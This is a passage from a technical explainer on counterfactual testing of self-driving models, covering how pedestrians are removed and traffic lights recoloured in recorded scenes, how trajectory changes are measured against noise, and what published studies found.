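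2. A segmentation model called SAM, prompted with the box and the position of the torso, outlined the person's pixels. The researchers clipped this mask to the box and then dilated it, which means they enlarged it, by 9 pixels. Without some margin, a blurred rim of the person could remain as a silhouette.
3. The inpainting model LaMa filled the hole with background.
4. One of their six driving models also uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. For this model, they deleted the laser points inside the pedestrian's box.

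The method's main advantage is that the mask determines where the image may change, but the content inside the mask is only an estimate. If a second person was standing behind the first, the tool may erase both or leave half a body. *DualEraser* (2026) reports that its removal tool can leave an object broken if the removed one partly covered it. Deleting the pedestrian's LiDAR points also leaves a gap where an empty street would have returned a signal, because the laser beams would have reached the road or a wall behind.

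Panda and colleagues used a similar pipeline to make 3,062 edited images. The detector YOLOv8 drew boxes around the objects, a newer version of SAM outlined them, and Google's Gemini filled the holes left by removing them. The team filled the holes with realistic background instead of simply blacking out or blurring the objects because a street with a black rectangle in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the model might react to the rectangle. They attribute any change in the plan to the missing object. Realistic filling makes this more plausible, but it doesn't show how much the filling itself changes the plan.

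### Turning a red lamp green

Recolouring a signal looks easier than removing a pedestrian because the signal can stay where it is. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that recolours signals automatically to test software that detects traffic lights. The tool cuts the signal out of the image, fills the gap, and shifts the hue so that red becomes green. It then turns the cut-out upside down, because the red lamp belongs at the top of a signal and the green one at the bottom, and blends it back into its old position. It also recolours arrows, so a red left arrow becomes a green left arrow.

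The flip avoids putting a green lamp in the red position, an obvious mistake, but it also turns any visors over the lamps upside down. For seven of the tool's twelve types of edit, including the colour change, human inspectors judged between 32 and 56 percent of the images unnatural on the dataset they inspected. Lu and colleagues found that these images did little harm when used to retrain detectors. They are a more serious problem for a causal test, because if the driving model doesn't recognise the odd-looking signal as green, the car stays stopped and the engineer may conclude that the light was irrelevant.

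Turning a red light green also takes two operations, switching one lamp off and another on, and image editors are much worse at switching lamps off. Hu and colleagues measured this for vehicle brake lights, using a separate vision-language model to judge whether the lights were on or off. The editor InstructPix2Pix succeeded in 91 percent of cases when asked to switch brake lights on and in 14 percent when asked to switch them off. The rates were 95 and 72 percent for FLUX, a newer editor, and 95 and 76 percent for the team's own specialised editor. They did not test traffic signals, but if the same holds there, a typical failure would be a signal with red and green lit together, which a driving model might reasonably treat as red.

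The general editors also repainted between 4 and 88 percent of the vehicle's body, although the only requested change was to the lamps. The specialised editor changed less than 0.2 percent because, as a last step, Hu and colleagues kept its output only inside the lamp area and restored the original pixels everywhere else. Engineers could add that step to any of the methods in this section.

### Asking for the change in words

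Current image editors accept a written instruction, such as "make the traffic light green and leave everything else alone". Nobody has to draw a mask, and one tool can recolour signals, remove people and insert them. However, the editor regenerates the whole picture, so it may also change things the instruction said to leave alone, such as parked cars.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, automated the process for a driving model with a single front camera. First, a YOLO detector listed the objects in the image. A vision-language model then used the image and this list to propose at most one edit that suited the scene, for example adding a pedestrian only where there was a crosswalk. A program checked the proposal against a list of ten permitted edits, all changes to traffic lights, pedestrians or stop signs. If the proposal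 passed, the image editor FireRed-Image-Edit carried it out. The researchers then reran the driving model on the edited image, keeping the car's past motion and intended route the same.

They processed 1,000 scenes and obtained 615 edited images:

| Edit | Images |
|---|---|
| Green light to red | 193 |
| Pedestrian added | 145 |
| Red light to green | 95 |
| Stop sign added | 46 |
| Traffic light added | 46 |
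| Yellow light to green | 41 |
| Stop sign removed | 25 |
| Pedestrian removed | 14 |
| Traffic light removed | 7 |
| Stop sign moved | 3 |

Most of these edits give the car a new reason to stop. Explaining an existing stop requires removing a reason instead. The two edits needed at the junction, changing a red light to green and removing a pedestrian, account for 109 of the 615 images, and the researchers left the 14 pedestrian removals out of their main analysis. Each scene received at most one edit, so the set has no scene with both changes and can't be used for a two-by-two test.

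Gagvani and colleagues published examples of failures. In one, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it added a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. They also list a third type of failure, in which the edit is clearly visible but the planned trajectory hardly changes. This third type should not count as a failed edit, because the lack of response may be what the engineer wants to know about the model, and discarding such cases would leave only scenes in which the model responded.

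In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decided which edits to keep by looking only at the images. They used the editor FLUX.2-klein to remove the vehicle ahead, insert a pedestrian, or change the whole picture to night or rain, aiming for 400 valid pairs of each type. Two people checked every image to confirm that the requested change was complete, that the road, other road users and camera viewpoint were unchanged, and that the picture looked like a photograph. When an image failed, the researchers ran the editor again with a new random seed or chose a different scene. They rejected 1.82 percent of the first attempts.

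This figure is much lower than the amount of repainting that Hu and colleagues measured, though the editors and tasks were different. The difference may be partly because people notice a missing car much more readily than a slight change in a wall's texture, while a network might respond to either. Subtracting the edited image from the original shows every pixel that changed and takes almost no time.

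*LangDriveCTRL* (2025) edits whole recorded driving scenes from written instructions. It can remove, replace and insert vehicles and change how they behave. Its test deliberately used scenes with few pedestrians because the work concentrates on vehicles, so the results show little about how well such a system would remove pedestrians from a crossing.

Editing by words causes another problem in the fourth scene of the two-by-two test, where the light is green and the crossing is empty. If the editor generates that image from scratch, its green lamp and empty road will differ slightly from those in the two singly edited images, and these differences can create a false interaction between the light and the pedestrian. With masks, the engineer can avoid this by pasting the lamp from one edited image and the empty crossing from the other into the original.

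### Shadows, reflections and glare

A pedestrian affects more of the image than the pixels of their body. *BeyondMasks* (2026), a benchmark for removing objects from video, groups these effects by physical mechanism: shadows, reflections (in mirrors, glass and water), the tint a translucent object gives to what lies behind it, light from lamps, and marks such as ripples and footprints. After a pedestrian is removed, their shadow may remain on the crossing, or their reflection may remain in a shop window. After a red signal is recoloured green, a red streak may remain on wet asphalt.

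Many tools miss the shadow or reflection of the object they remove. *DORS* (2026) presents a tool for removing one object from among many similar ones, and acknowledges that it often removes the object but leaves these traces behind. The checklist in *EffectLearner* (2026) can help an inspector find them. For shadows, it recommends using other objects to work out the direction of the light, looking at the surfaces where the shadow should fall, and separating it from neighbouring shadows that have to stay.

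Other tools are trained to remove an object together with its traces, such as shadows. *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025) presents ObjectClear, which was trained on pairs of images with and without an object and its effects, some photographed and some simulated. It may change pixels outside the user's mask, because shadows fall there, so the engineer gives up some control over where the image changes. Restoring the original pixels everywhere outside the pedestrian's mask would bring the shadow back, so the engineer has to keep the edited pixels where the shadow was too.

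*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared ObjectClear with two other removal tools on driving scenes. Five people each rated 100 clips from 1 to 5. They first saw only the edited picture and judged whether it looked real, then compared it side by side with the original.

| Mean rating | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
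|---|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Removal of the object and quality of the filling | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Removal of shadows, reflections and similar effects | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Preservation of the rest of the image | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.65 | 4.61 |

ObjectClear outperformed both alternatives by the widest margin on shadows and reflections. Although it may alter pixels outside the mask, it also received the highest rating for preserving the rest of the image. Manalu and colleagues used it for their experiments, but still inspected every result and excluded scenes in which traces of the object remained, such as one where a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its tail lights was still on the road.

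### Every lamp, camera and frame

A driving model usually gets several views of the same object, and an edit that misses one of them leaves the cause in place. If a signal is repeated, the edit has to recolour every head that applies to the car. Lu and colleagues switch all red lights in the image to green and all green ones to red. Signals that matched before the edit still match, and any visible signal for the cross traffic changes the opposite way, roughly as it would in reality.

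Finding all the signal heads is not easy. Panda and colleagues tried to determine the colour of 531 traffic lights from their pixels and succeeded for only 119, or 22.4 percent. They attribute the failures to grey housings, darkness and overexposure. An automatic tool that looks for red pixels would probably miss many of these lights, but the driving model might still detect them.

Researchers have dealt with multiple cameras in different ways. Yang and colleagues edited only the front image and kept only frames in which the pedestrian appeared in no other camera. This makes the edit complete but excludes pedestrians who are also visible from the side, including many at close range. Panda and colleagues replaced the other cameras' images with zeros and gave the model one still image instead of a sequence. This removes the inconsistency between cameras, but the input is unlike anything the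 model receives on the road, so its responses may not carry over to normal driving.

Manalu and colleagues edited every camera view in which the object appeared. In each view, a detector found the object in the first frame where it was visible, a segmentation model outlined it with a mask, and a video model carried the mask through the later frames. They corrected the masks by hand. For Alpamayo 1.5, which uses four cameras, 157 objects required 1,332 masks, or about 8.5 per object.

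Keeping an edit consistent over time is harder than making it complete. ObjectClear treats each frame as a separate picture, so the background it fills in may flicker. DiffuEraser is designed for video, yet it received the lowest ratings of the three. The position of the edit can also be unstable when the lamps are small. Hu and colleagues found that when they located lamps separately in each image, the centre of the edited lamp jumped noticeably between consecutive steps 41 percent of the time. Anchoring the lamps to a three-dimensional model of the vehicle reduced this to 32 percent. A signal that jitters from frame to frame could look like a flashing one, which has a different meaning in traffic.

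### Checking the result

A person who knows what to expect can overlook a faint silhouette, so Yang and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, a detector that plays no part in the driving, on the images before and after each edit. It found the target pedestrian in 100 percent of the originals and in 8.5 percent of the images after removal.

When a removal fails, the model still responds to what is left of the pedestrian, so the pedestrian seems less important than they are. There is a hint of this in the study, which divided the plan's movement after a removal by its movement after an unrelated change of lighting. Across the six models, this ratio was 0.23 to 0.47 for all edits and 0.30 to 0.64 for those the detector had verified. An engineer explaining a single stop can't average over scenes and should reject an edit that fails.

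However, a person detector will pass an image in which only the pedestrian's shadow remains, and it does not show whether the filled patch affects the plan. To test this, Yang and colleagues pasted inpainted patches onto empty road, so that any change in the plan had to come from the patch. The change was 5 to 17 percent of the effect of removing a pedestrian, which supports Panda and colleagues' reasoning about realistic backgrounds. In the previous section's invented example, removing the pedestrian under a green light lengthened the plan by 6 m, and at 17 percent the patch would account for about 1 m of that. Plain road is easy to fill, though, and a patch that has to continue a crowd or the stripes of a crossing might have a larger effect.

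Both checks have to be adapted for recoloured signals. To measure the artefact, the engineer can cut out the red signal and blend it back in, still red. To check the colour, the engineer can run a traffic-light detector, which should report green where it previously reported red. Lu and colleagues use the same comparison to test detectors, so they treat a mismatch as the detector's error. The accuracy of the detectors they tested fell by 36.5 percent on average across edits to traffic lights. Either the edit or the detector could therefore be at fault in a mismatch, and somebody has to look at the picture to tell which.

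Researchers could also avoid inpainting. Yang and colleagues plan to record the same scene with and without a pedestrian from their own vehicle, and to re-render the images from a three-dimensional reconstruction. The empty crossing would then come from a recording instead of an inpainting tool, although the clouds and other traffic will change between the two recordings. The method is better suited to planned tests than to a stop that has already happened.

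### What else should change with the light

A technically perfect edit can still produce an unrealistic scene. If the engineer changes only the lamp, the car has a green light while the cross traffic, which had green in the recording, keeps driving through the junction. A good model would wait for that traffic, so the car would stay stopped in all four scenes of the two-by-two test, and the engineer would learn nothing about the effect of either the light or the pedestrian. The simplest remedy is to pick a moment when no cross traffic is in view. Otherwise, the engineer can remove the crossing vehicles from all four versions and confirm that the car still stops in the one with the red light and the pedestrian.

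The alternative is to change everything that would be different in a real green phase. The cross traffic has stopped, the pedestrians' signal is red, and the vehicle ahead has released its brakes and is pulling away. This scene is more natural, and it shows how the car would behave the next time the signal turns green, whereas changing only the lamp shows whether the plan depended on the light when the car stopped. If the model ignores signals and follows the vehicle ahead, the car will stay where it is when only the lamp changes but set off when the whole scene does, and an engineer could easily and mistakenly credit the green light. Judea Pearl draws a similar distinction between direct and total effects.

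Changing only the lamp may produce a scene unlike any in the model's training data, in which case the model's response means little. This is more of a concern when cross traffic is streaming past than when the junction is otherwise quiet, because every green phase begins with a moment when the lamp has changed and nobody has reacted yet. The vehicle ahead is still standing with its brake lights on, and a slow pedestrian may still be on the crossing. Drivers encounter this moment at nearly every junction, and recordings of their driving include it.

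The engineer can also change one version into the other in stages, first changing the lamp, then switching off the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, then removing the vehicle, and running the model after each step. The step at which the car sets off narrows down what was holding it, though with several possible causes the order of the steps can affect the answer. In still images, this method depends on switching off brake lights, the edit that editors do worst. In the reconstructed scenes of Hu and colleagues, the other vehicles drive themselves and their brake lights are set by their planned braking, so this kind of simulation is better suited to changing the whole scene.

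If a car in the next lane had also stopped for the pedestrian, removing the pedestrian leaves that car stopped at an empty crossing. This looks normal under a red light, but under a green light the car has no visible reason to be stopped, and a cautious model might slow down because of it.

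## How is a real response told apart from noise when the car is already standing still?

A driving model rarely plans exactly the same trajectory twice, even from the same images. Before attributing a change in the trajectory to the light or the pedestrian, the engineer needs a way to measure such changes and must know how large they get when nothing relevant has changed. A standing car is harder to test because its zero speed is one of the model's inputs and may be enough to keep it stopped.

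### What to compare

A stop-or-go label answers the question most directly, but it depends on the threshold the engineer chooses. The two-by-two test above used 2 metres in five seconds. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) counts a false stop at a green light when the predicted speed falls below 1.0 m/s although the human driver went ahead. For tests with an obstacle close in front, *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan a near-stop if it covers less than 8 metres. A plan that moves forward 5 metres and stops is therefore a "go" by the 2-metre rule but a near-stop by the 8-metre rule.

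Planned speed and planned distance are graded, so they also register changes that don't cross a line. Many studies use a third measure, the displacement between two trajectories. If X and Y are two plans with positions at the same N moments, their mean displacement is

M(X, Y) = (1/N) Σₜ ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖

or, in words, the distance between the two planned positions at each moment, averaged over all moments. Yang and colleagues use 26 moments, from 0 to 2.5 seconds. Panda and colleagues also report the final deviation, which is the distance between the two end points.

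Mean displacement is usually much smaller than the change in planned distance, so a threshold chosen for one measure can't be reused for the other. For example, a car that pulls away from rest at 1.6 m/s² covers 5 metres in 2.5 seconds, but its mean displacement from a plan to stay put is only about 1.7 metres, because the early positions are close to the start.

### Why the sign matters

Displacement is a length and can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a plan got longer or shorter. Suppose the model's original plan creeps forward slightly, and two different edits change it as follows (the numbers are invented):

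| Time | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3 m | 0 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 s | 0.6 m | 0 m | 1.2 m |
| 3 s | 0.9 m | 0 m | 1.8 m |
| 4 s | 1.2 m | 0 m | 2.4 m |
| 5 s | 1.5 m | 0 m | 3.0 m |
| Mean displacement from original | | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Change in planned distance | | −1.5 m | +1.5 m |

After edit A the car stops creeping, while after edit B it passes the 2-metre limit and counts as driving off. The displacement is 0.9 metres for both edits, so reporting only that figure would not distinguish them.

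For the light, the natural signed measure is the planned distance after the edit minus the planned distance before it, or whether the plan crosses the stop line. Sudhakar and colleagues use the stop line to count red-light violations. For the pedestrian, the direction of the change relative to the person matters more. Yang and colleagues compute the clearance between the car's planned positions and where the pedestrian walked next, subtracting 1.0 metre for half the car's width and 0.4 metres for the person. They leave speed out because the same braking can be safe or unsafe depending on where the person is. They count a response as avoidance only if the plan moved by at least 0.5 metres and the average clearance grew by at least 0.5 metres. Among 121 plans that had moved, the clearance increased in 43 and decreased in 42, a difference that displacement alone would not have shown.

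Cercola and colleagues also split displacement into a part along the road and a part across it. A plan that swings around the pedestrian without slowing can have a large displacement, but almost all of it is sideways.

### Seeds, samples and the noise floor

Some of the noise comes from the random numbers a model draws while planning. Using the same draws in every version of the scene removes much of this noise. *CounterPlay (2026)*, which replays simulated drives in different driving styles, shares the draws between replays because differences in outcome could otherwise reflect sampling as well as style. Sharing draws probably works less well for a VLA that writes text before it plans. Once an edit to the scene changes one word of that text, the remaining draws apply to a different sentence, and the two runs can diverge by chance.

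A single seed may also be unrepresentative, so researchers average over several. Panda and colleagues average the sampled trajectories point by point and compare the averages. They did not use the sample closest to the reference, as is common in trajectory forecasting, because an edited scene might produce one such trajectory by luck, making the edit seem to have no effect. Averaging within a run did not remove all the noise. When they ranked the objects in each scene by influence, fewer than 6 percent kept the same rank across three seeds.

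An average can also describe a plan that the model never produced. If the car stays at 0 metres in three of six samples and drives 20 metres in the other three, the mean is 10 metres, which looks like a cautious start. Reporting both the mean and the share of samples in which the car sets off avoids this mistake.

The variation that remains sets the noise floor. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured it for PlanT 2.0, a planner that takes a list of objects instead of images. Its output changes slightly when the same objects appear in a different order, although the order means nothing. From simulations of this effect, they took the 99th percentiles as thresholds: 2.0 m/s for planned speed and 1.5 metres for the mean displacement of the planned path. They then removed objects one at a time and computed

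R = max(change in speed / 2.0 m/s, path displacement / 1.5 m)

An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. For example, if removing a vehicle changes the planned speed by 3.0 m/s and the path by 0.6 metres, R is 1.5, the larger of 1.5 and 0.4, so the vehicle is relevant.

These thresholds would be a poor choice for the car at the junction. PlanT's path consists of points spaced 1 metre apart along the route, regardless of timing, so a car that sets off along the route it was already following has a path displacement of zero. The change could show up only in the speed, which PlanT derives from planned positions about one second ahead. By then, a car pulling away at 1.6 m/s² has reached only about 1.4 m/s, so an ordinary start would fall below the 2.0 m/s threshold and be classed as noise.

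The engineer should therefore measure the floor in all four versions of the scene. A plan to stay put can hardly get shorter, so it varies little from seed to seed, while a plan to drive 14 metres may vary by several metres. If the test compares averages of six samples, the floor must also be calculated from averages of six, which vary less than single samples by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of six). Even then, one in a hundred comparisons with no real effect will exceed a 99th-percentile floor, so four independent comparisons have about a 4 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

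### Control edits

Different seeds don't show how much a model reacts to irrelevant changes in the picture. For that, the engineer needs a control edit. Yang and colleagues made daytime images look like night by darkening them, reducing the colour, adding a blue tint and adding grain. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9 percent of the altered images. They compared two displacements:

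- F = M(original plan, plan with the pedestrian removed)
- I = M(original plan, plan with the lighting changed)

The "causal faithfulness ratio" is the average of F divided by the average of I. If removing pedestrians moves the plan by 0.3 metres on average and changing the lighting moves it by 0.9 metres, the ratio is one third. A model that responds to pedestrians and ignores lighting should score well above 1. The ratios in the previous section, all below 1, were calculated this way.

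A low ratio is a warning sign, but its exact value depends on how dark the engineer makes the picture. The lighting edit changes nearly every pixel, while the removal changes only a few. A milder lighting edit would presumably move the plan less and raise the ratio, even though the model treats pedestrians the same way. Darkness is also somewhat relevant to a moving car, since a careful driver may slow down at night.

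For a car waiting at a red light, the ratio can be misleading. A good model keeps the car stopped with or without the pedestrian, so F is close to zero and the model appears not to detect people. The comparison is informative only when the light is green.

A control edit used to explain a single stop should resemble the real edit in size and position. Both artefact checks described earlier do this. One blends the red signal back in while it is still red, and the other pastes an inpainted patch onto empty road. Another option is to remove someone the car doesn't need to react to, such as a person standing on the pavement. Yang and colleagues score this control as exp(−M / 0.5 m), where M is how far the plan moves. The score is 1 if the plan doesn't move and about 0.37 if it moves by half a metre. They count a pedestrian as needing no reaction if the plan made without that person stays at least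 1 metre from the person's position.

### When the car's own speed keeps it there

Even with these safeguards, the car may stay stopped in all four scenes. One possible explanation is the inertia problem described earlier, in which the model has learned that a standing car stays standing. Codevilla and colleagues had given their model the car's speed because a single image doesn't show whether to accelerate or brake. They counted the drives that failed because the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as they added more training data of the same kind, and some failures remained even with their speed-prediction remedy.

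Later methods have made progress. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving (2021)* reports a reduction of more than 75 percent with a model that first identifies which inputs cause the expert's actions. But Sudhakar and colleagues still describe models that stop well but cannot resume. Launches from rest make up only about 2.8 percent of their frames, so mistakes on them have little effect on the average training error. They gave launches and hard braking extra weight in training and also trained the model to output the state of the light. With both changes, the model crossed the stop line on red slightly less often, but its false stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 percent.

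Data on the car's own motion can outweigh the camera images in moving traffic too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) blanked every camera of a planner called VAD in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and found that its planning scores barely changed, whereas a false speed of 100 m/s produced absurd trajectories. Cercola and colleagues found that removing the motion history from Alpamayo 1.5 shifted its plan along the road about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras removes the traffic light, the pedestrian and everything else, so if it hardly affects a plan, recolouring one lamp is unlikely to do more.

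Zero speed can therefore explain why the car stays stopped, but not why it stopped, because it was still moving when it began to brake.

The rest of the recording can be used for a simple check, because the car was still at zero speed when the light really turned green and the crossing cleared. If the model plans to set off in those frames, zero speed alone is not enough to keep the model from setting off. The check is imperfect because the vehicle ahead may also have started moving, and the model may be following it.

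### Replaying the scene with the car moving

The car stood still in most of Yang and colleagues' recordings from one dataset, so they reran each scene with the input speed set to 4 and 8 m/s. They looked only at cases where the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 metre of that person's recorded path. This increased the number of usable cases from 53 to 787. They didn't have the car's plans for the scenes with altered lighting at these speeds, so they couldn't check whether a response exceeded the effect of that control edit.

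The replay depends on the model using a speed that contradicts its images. A model that takes several frames receives images of a street that isn't moving, along with a speed of 8 m/s. *Speed in the Blind Spot (2026)* reports that vision-language models given a false speed rely on it strongly and don't reliably check it against the images. The false speed will therefore probably affect the plan, but it also biases the plan toward driving on, because a moving car in the training data usually keeps moving. The engineer should compare the plans for the four scenes with each other at the same speed, not with the plans made at rest.

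Many models also take past positions as input, and these must match the invented speed. Gagvani and colleagues built two complete histories for their model, one of a stopped car and one of a car moving steadily at 5.96 m/s, the median speed of the moving cars in their data. They used the histories to study the model's internal features, but the same approach would also work for the junction. Running all four scenes with both histories gives eight runs and tests the car's own motion as a third possible cause, alongside the light and the pedestrian.

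The car also needs room to brake. For a car moving at speed v towards a pedestrian d metres away, Yang and colleagues calculate the deceleration needed to stop short as

a = v² / (2 · max(d − 2, 0.5))

If the pedestrian is 6 metres ahead, stopping from 4 m/s requires a comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s², but stopping from 8 m/s requires 8 m/s², close to the limit of a car's brakes on a dry road. The replay is even less suitable for testing the light. A car that starts at the stop line can't stop before it, however slowly it is moving, so a plan that continues through the junction doesn't show that the model ignores red lights. The replay can test the light only if the car had stopped well short of the line.

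### Going back to the start of the braking

Editing the frames in which the braking began avoids having to invent a speed, because the car's recorded motion is real and matches the images. There is also usually room to stop. For a similar reason, Cercola and colleagues select recorded moments when the car was moving at 4 m/s or faster and a stationary object was 8 to 45 metres ahead. However, their aim is to find out which inputs the plan depends on rather than to explain a particular stop.

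This remedy assumes that the recording goes back far enough and that the light and the pedestrian were already in view. The signal is also smaller at a distance, so a faulty edit is harder to spot. If a human was driving, the engineer first has to confirm that the model also plans to brake when run on these frames.

The best frame to edit is the last one before the car slows, because a few moments later the falling speed in the motion history is itself a cue to keep braking.

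A short plan may end before the car has stopped. Braking from 8 m/s at 2 m/s² takes four seconds, so after 2.5 seconds the car is still moving at 3 m/s and has covered 13.75 metres. Without braking, it would have covered 20 metres. The signed change in planned distance captures this 6.25-metre difference, which a stop-or-go label would miss.

### A procedure for the junction

1. Before running any edits, choose the measures: planned distance over five seconds, a stop defined as less than 2 metres, and clearance to the pedestrian wherever one is present.
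2. Make and check the four versions of the scene. Run each with the same 30 seeds, and record the mean distance and the share of runs that set off. Confirm that the model plans to stop in the original.
3. Run each version with a few hundred more seeds. Compare averages of 30 runs drawn at random from the same version, and take the 99th percentile of the differences as the noise floor.
4. Run the control edits under both the red and the green light. The threshold for a real response is the noise floor or the largest control effect, whichever is greater.
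5. If the car sets off in the scene with a green light and an empty crossing, and the change exceeds the threshold, the single edits give the answer: the light if only recolouring it releases the car, the pedestrian if only the removal does, either one if neither edit does, and both together if both do. A change that crosses the 2-metre line but stays below the threshold leaves the question undecided.
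6. If the car stays stopped in all four scenes, run them again with a moving history. Suppose the plan now keeps going when the light is green and the crossing is empty. The answer to why the car is still standing is then its own zero speed. If the plan brakes to a halt even there, look for another cause, such as a second signal or the vehicle ahead.
7. To find out why the car stopped, and not why it is still waiting, repeat steps 2 to 5 on the last frames before the braking. Count a plan as a "go" if it crosses the stop line or, when the plan is too short to reach the line, if it no longer slows down.

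## What have such tests found in current driving models?

Researchers have removed objects from driving scenes and rerun the model since at least 2018. Their results suggest that traffic lights and pedestrians both affect the plans of current models, but only slightly in most scenes. They also suggest that a pedestrian can change the plan without causing the car to avoid them. Most of the studies make only one edit per scene, so at best they supply the middle columns of the two-by-two test.

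### Early tests

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a model that learned to drive by imitating about 60 days of expert driving. Other software draws the model's input, a picture of the scene from above, so the researchers could leave out an object without inpainting. They ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs and another 20 with and without other vehicles, keeping everything else the same. The model behaved correctly every time, which they took as confirmation that it responded to the right features. This is encouraging, but a model that fails in one scenario out of eight would still pass all 20 about 7 percent of the time. The model also did well in 20 scenarios with red lights, but the paper reports no matching runs with the light turned green.

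Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, came closer to the question about the junction. They trained a network to classify about a second of video from a human-driven car as "stop" or "go". When the output was "stop", they removed the vehicles and pedestrians one at a time and took the cause to be the object whose removal most raised the score for "go". They then compared it with the object human annotators had marked. On a strict measure of how well it located the marked object, the method scored 27.0 percent for crossing pedestrians and 81.0 percent for congestion. Choosing at random scored 7.1 and 5.5 percent, respectively.

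The procedure always picks an object, even if the output stays at "stop" after every removal. It also can't pick a traffic light. The dataset lists red lights among its six reasons for a change in driving, but Li and colleagues assumed that the cause was a vehicle or a pedestrian and left red-light stops out of the evaluation. They knew that causes could overlap, as when a car has stopped behind another at a red light and removing the car in front may not change anything.

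In a scene with a group of pedestrians on the road, removing any one of them raised the "go" score considerably, although the others were still in the way. The researchers suspected that masking a person inside the network also weakened the signal from the people next to them. When they inpainted each person in the image instead, the scores fell. The masking had made the stop look as if it depended on each pedestrian separately, when the remaining pedestrians were enough to cause it.

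Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, mostly tested the reverse, whether a prediction stays the same when irrelevant road users are removed. Their models were motion forecasters, which here predicted where the self-driving car itself would go. Five people viewed each recorded scene and marked the road users that had influenced the driver. Road users marked by at least one person counted as relevant, and these made up 13 percent of the total on average. The researchers then deleted all the others.

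Deleting the irrelevant road users should have made no difference, but it changed the forecasting error by 25 to 38 percent of its original size, depending on the model. The error is the average distance between the car's recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. In most scenes it changed by 0.1 metres or less, but in a few the change reached 8 metres. Averaged over the models, deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.131 metres, nearly as much as the 0.145 metres for deleting the relevant ones. The models look better when the numbers are equal, since deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones changed the error by 0.051 metres.

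One explanation the researchers offer is that the models use other vehicles to work out where the road is. After some deletions, the predicted paths broke the rules of the road layout, even though the models also had a detailed map. This matters for control edits because a model may use a parked car to locate the lane, even if no driver would react to that car. The models' inputs included traffic signals, but the researchers never changed them.

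### Removing one object at a time from Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues applied object removal to a current VLA, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, using the 210 street scenes and 3,062 edited images described earlier. For each removal they measured the mean displacement between the model's average plan before and after. These are the results for the main types of object, together with umbrellas for comparison:

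| Object removed | Number | Mean displacement | Range of the middle half | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m | 0.085–0.763 m | 3.931 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m | 0.089–0.703 m | 3.548 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m | 0.071–0.624 m | 4.534 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 m | 0.059–0.643 m | 5.276 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m | 0.054–0.393 m | 7.782 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 m | 0.029–0.316 m | 1.896 m |

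Traffic lights have a larger average effect than people or cars, a ranking that Panda and colleagues consider analogous to the objects' importance on the road. But the difference between traffic lights and people is only 2.4 centimetres, which is probably within sampling error given how spread out the results are. The two types also differ little in how often they had the largest effect in a scene. A traffic light came first in 7.7 percent of its appearances and a person in 7.9 percent. Neither stands out much from the average over all objects, which is 6.9 percent because one object in every scene has to come first.

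Size explains part of the ranking. Objects with the largest effect in their scene covered about 38,700 pixels on average, while those with the second-largest effect covered about 13,900. Buses and trucks fill a large part of the picture and may hide the road behind them. A traffic light is tiny by comparison, yet removing one moves the plan as much as removing a person.

Removing a red light moved the model's plan by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. If the model responded only to the presence of a signal, whatever its colour, we would expect the two distances to be similar.

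This is still weak evidence that the plan depends on the colour. Red and green lights appear in different scenes, and a car at a red light is more likely to be stopped, with people crossing in front of it. Panda and colleagues suggest that the plan of a car stopped at a red light is more constrained and predictable, so any removal shifts it more. The comparison also covers only the 22.4 percent of lights whose colour they could identify, and those were probably the brighter ones. Changing the same light from red to green would avoid these differences between scenes.

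Removing a light also differs from turning it green, because it leaves a junction with one signal fewer or none, where a careful driver might well slow down. The displacement doesn't show whether the plan became longer, as one would expect when a red light disappears.

### How small these effects are

The study has no control edit, so it is hard to tell how much of each displacement is noise. As a rough guide, removing umbrellas moved the plan by 0.284 metres on average, more than removing green lights did and more than half the 0.482 metres for traffic lights overall. The sample had only 20 umbrellas, and removing one may also change the person holding it, but the result suggests that a good part of the displacement for traffic lights has nothing to do with traffic rules. Manalu and colleagues divide the change in a plan after a removal by the change when they blank the cameras, which gives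 each model its own scale.

Another way to judge the size is to convert it into acceleration. If a removal changes the car's planned acceleration by a constant amount a, the two plans are ½at² apart after t seconds. Over a plan lasting T seconds, the mean displacement is aT²/6 and the distance between the end points is aT²/2, three times as much. In the study, the end points are 2.8 to 3.0 times as far apart as the mean for cars, people and traffic lights, so a constant change in acceleration fits the averages well.

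If the plans last 6.4 seconds, as Alpamayo's usually do, the mean displacement of 0.758 metres for red lights corresponds to a change in acceleration of about 0.11 m/s². A car pulling away normally, at 1.6 m/s², would give a mean displacement of 10.9 metres. The red-light average would be the same if one removal in 14 made the car pull away normally and the other 13 had no effect.

Removing any one of the 531 traffic lights produced a displacement of at most 4.5 metres. That could be a very slow start, at about 0.7 m/s², or a normal start in some of the model's random samples and no start in the others. Either way, removing a single light never turned a firm stop into a normal start in every sample.

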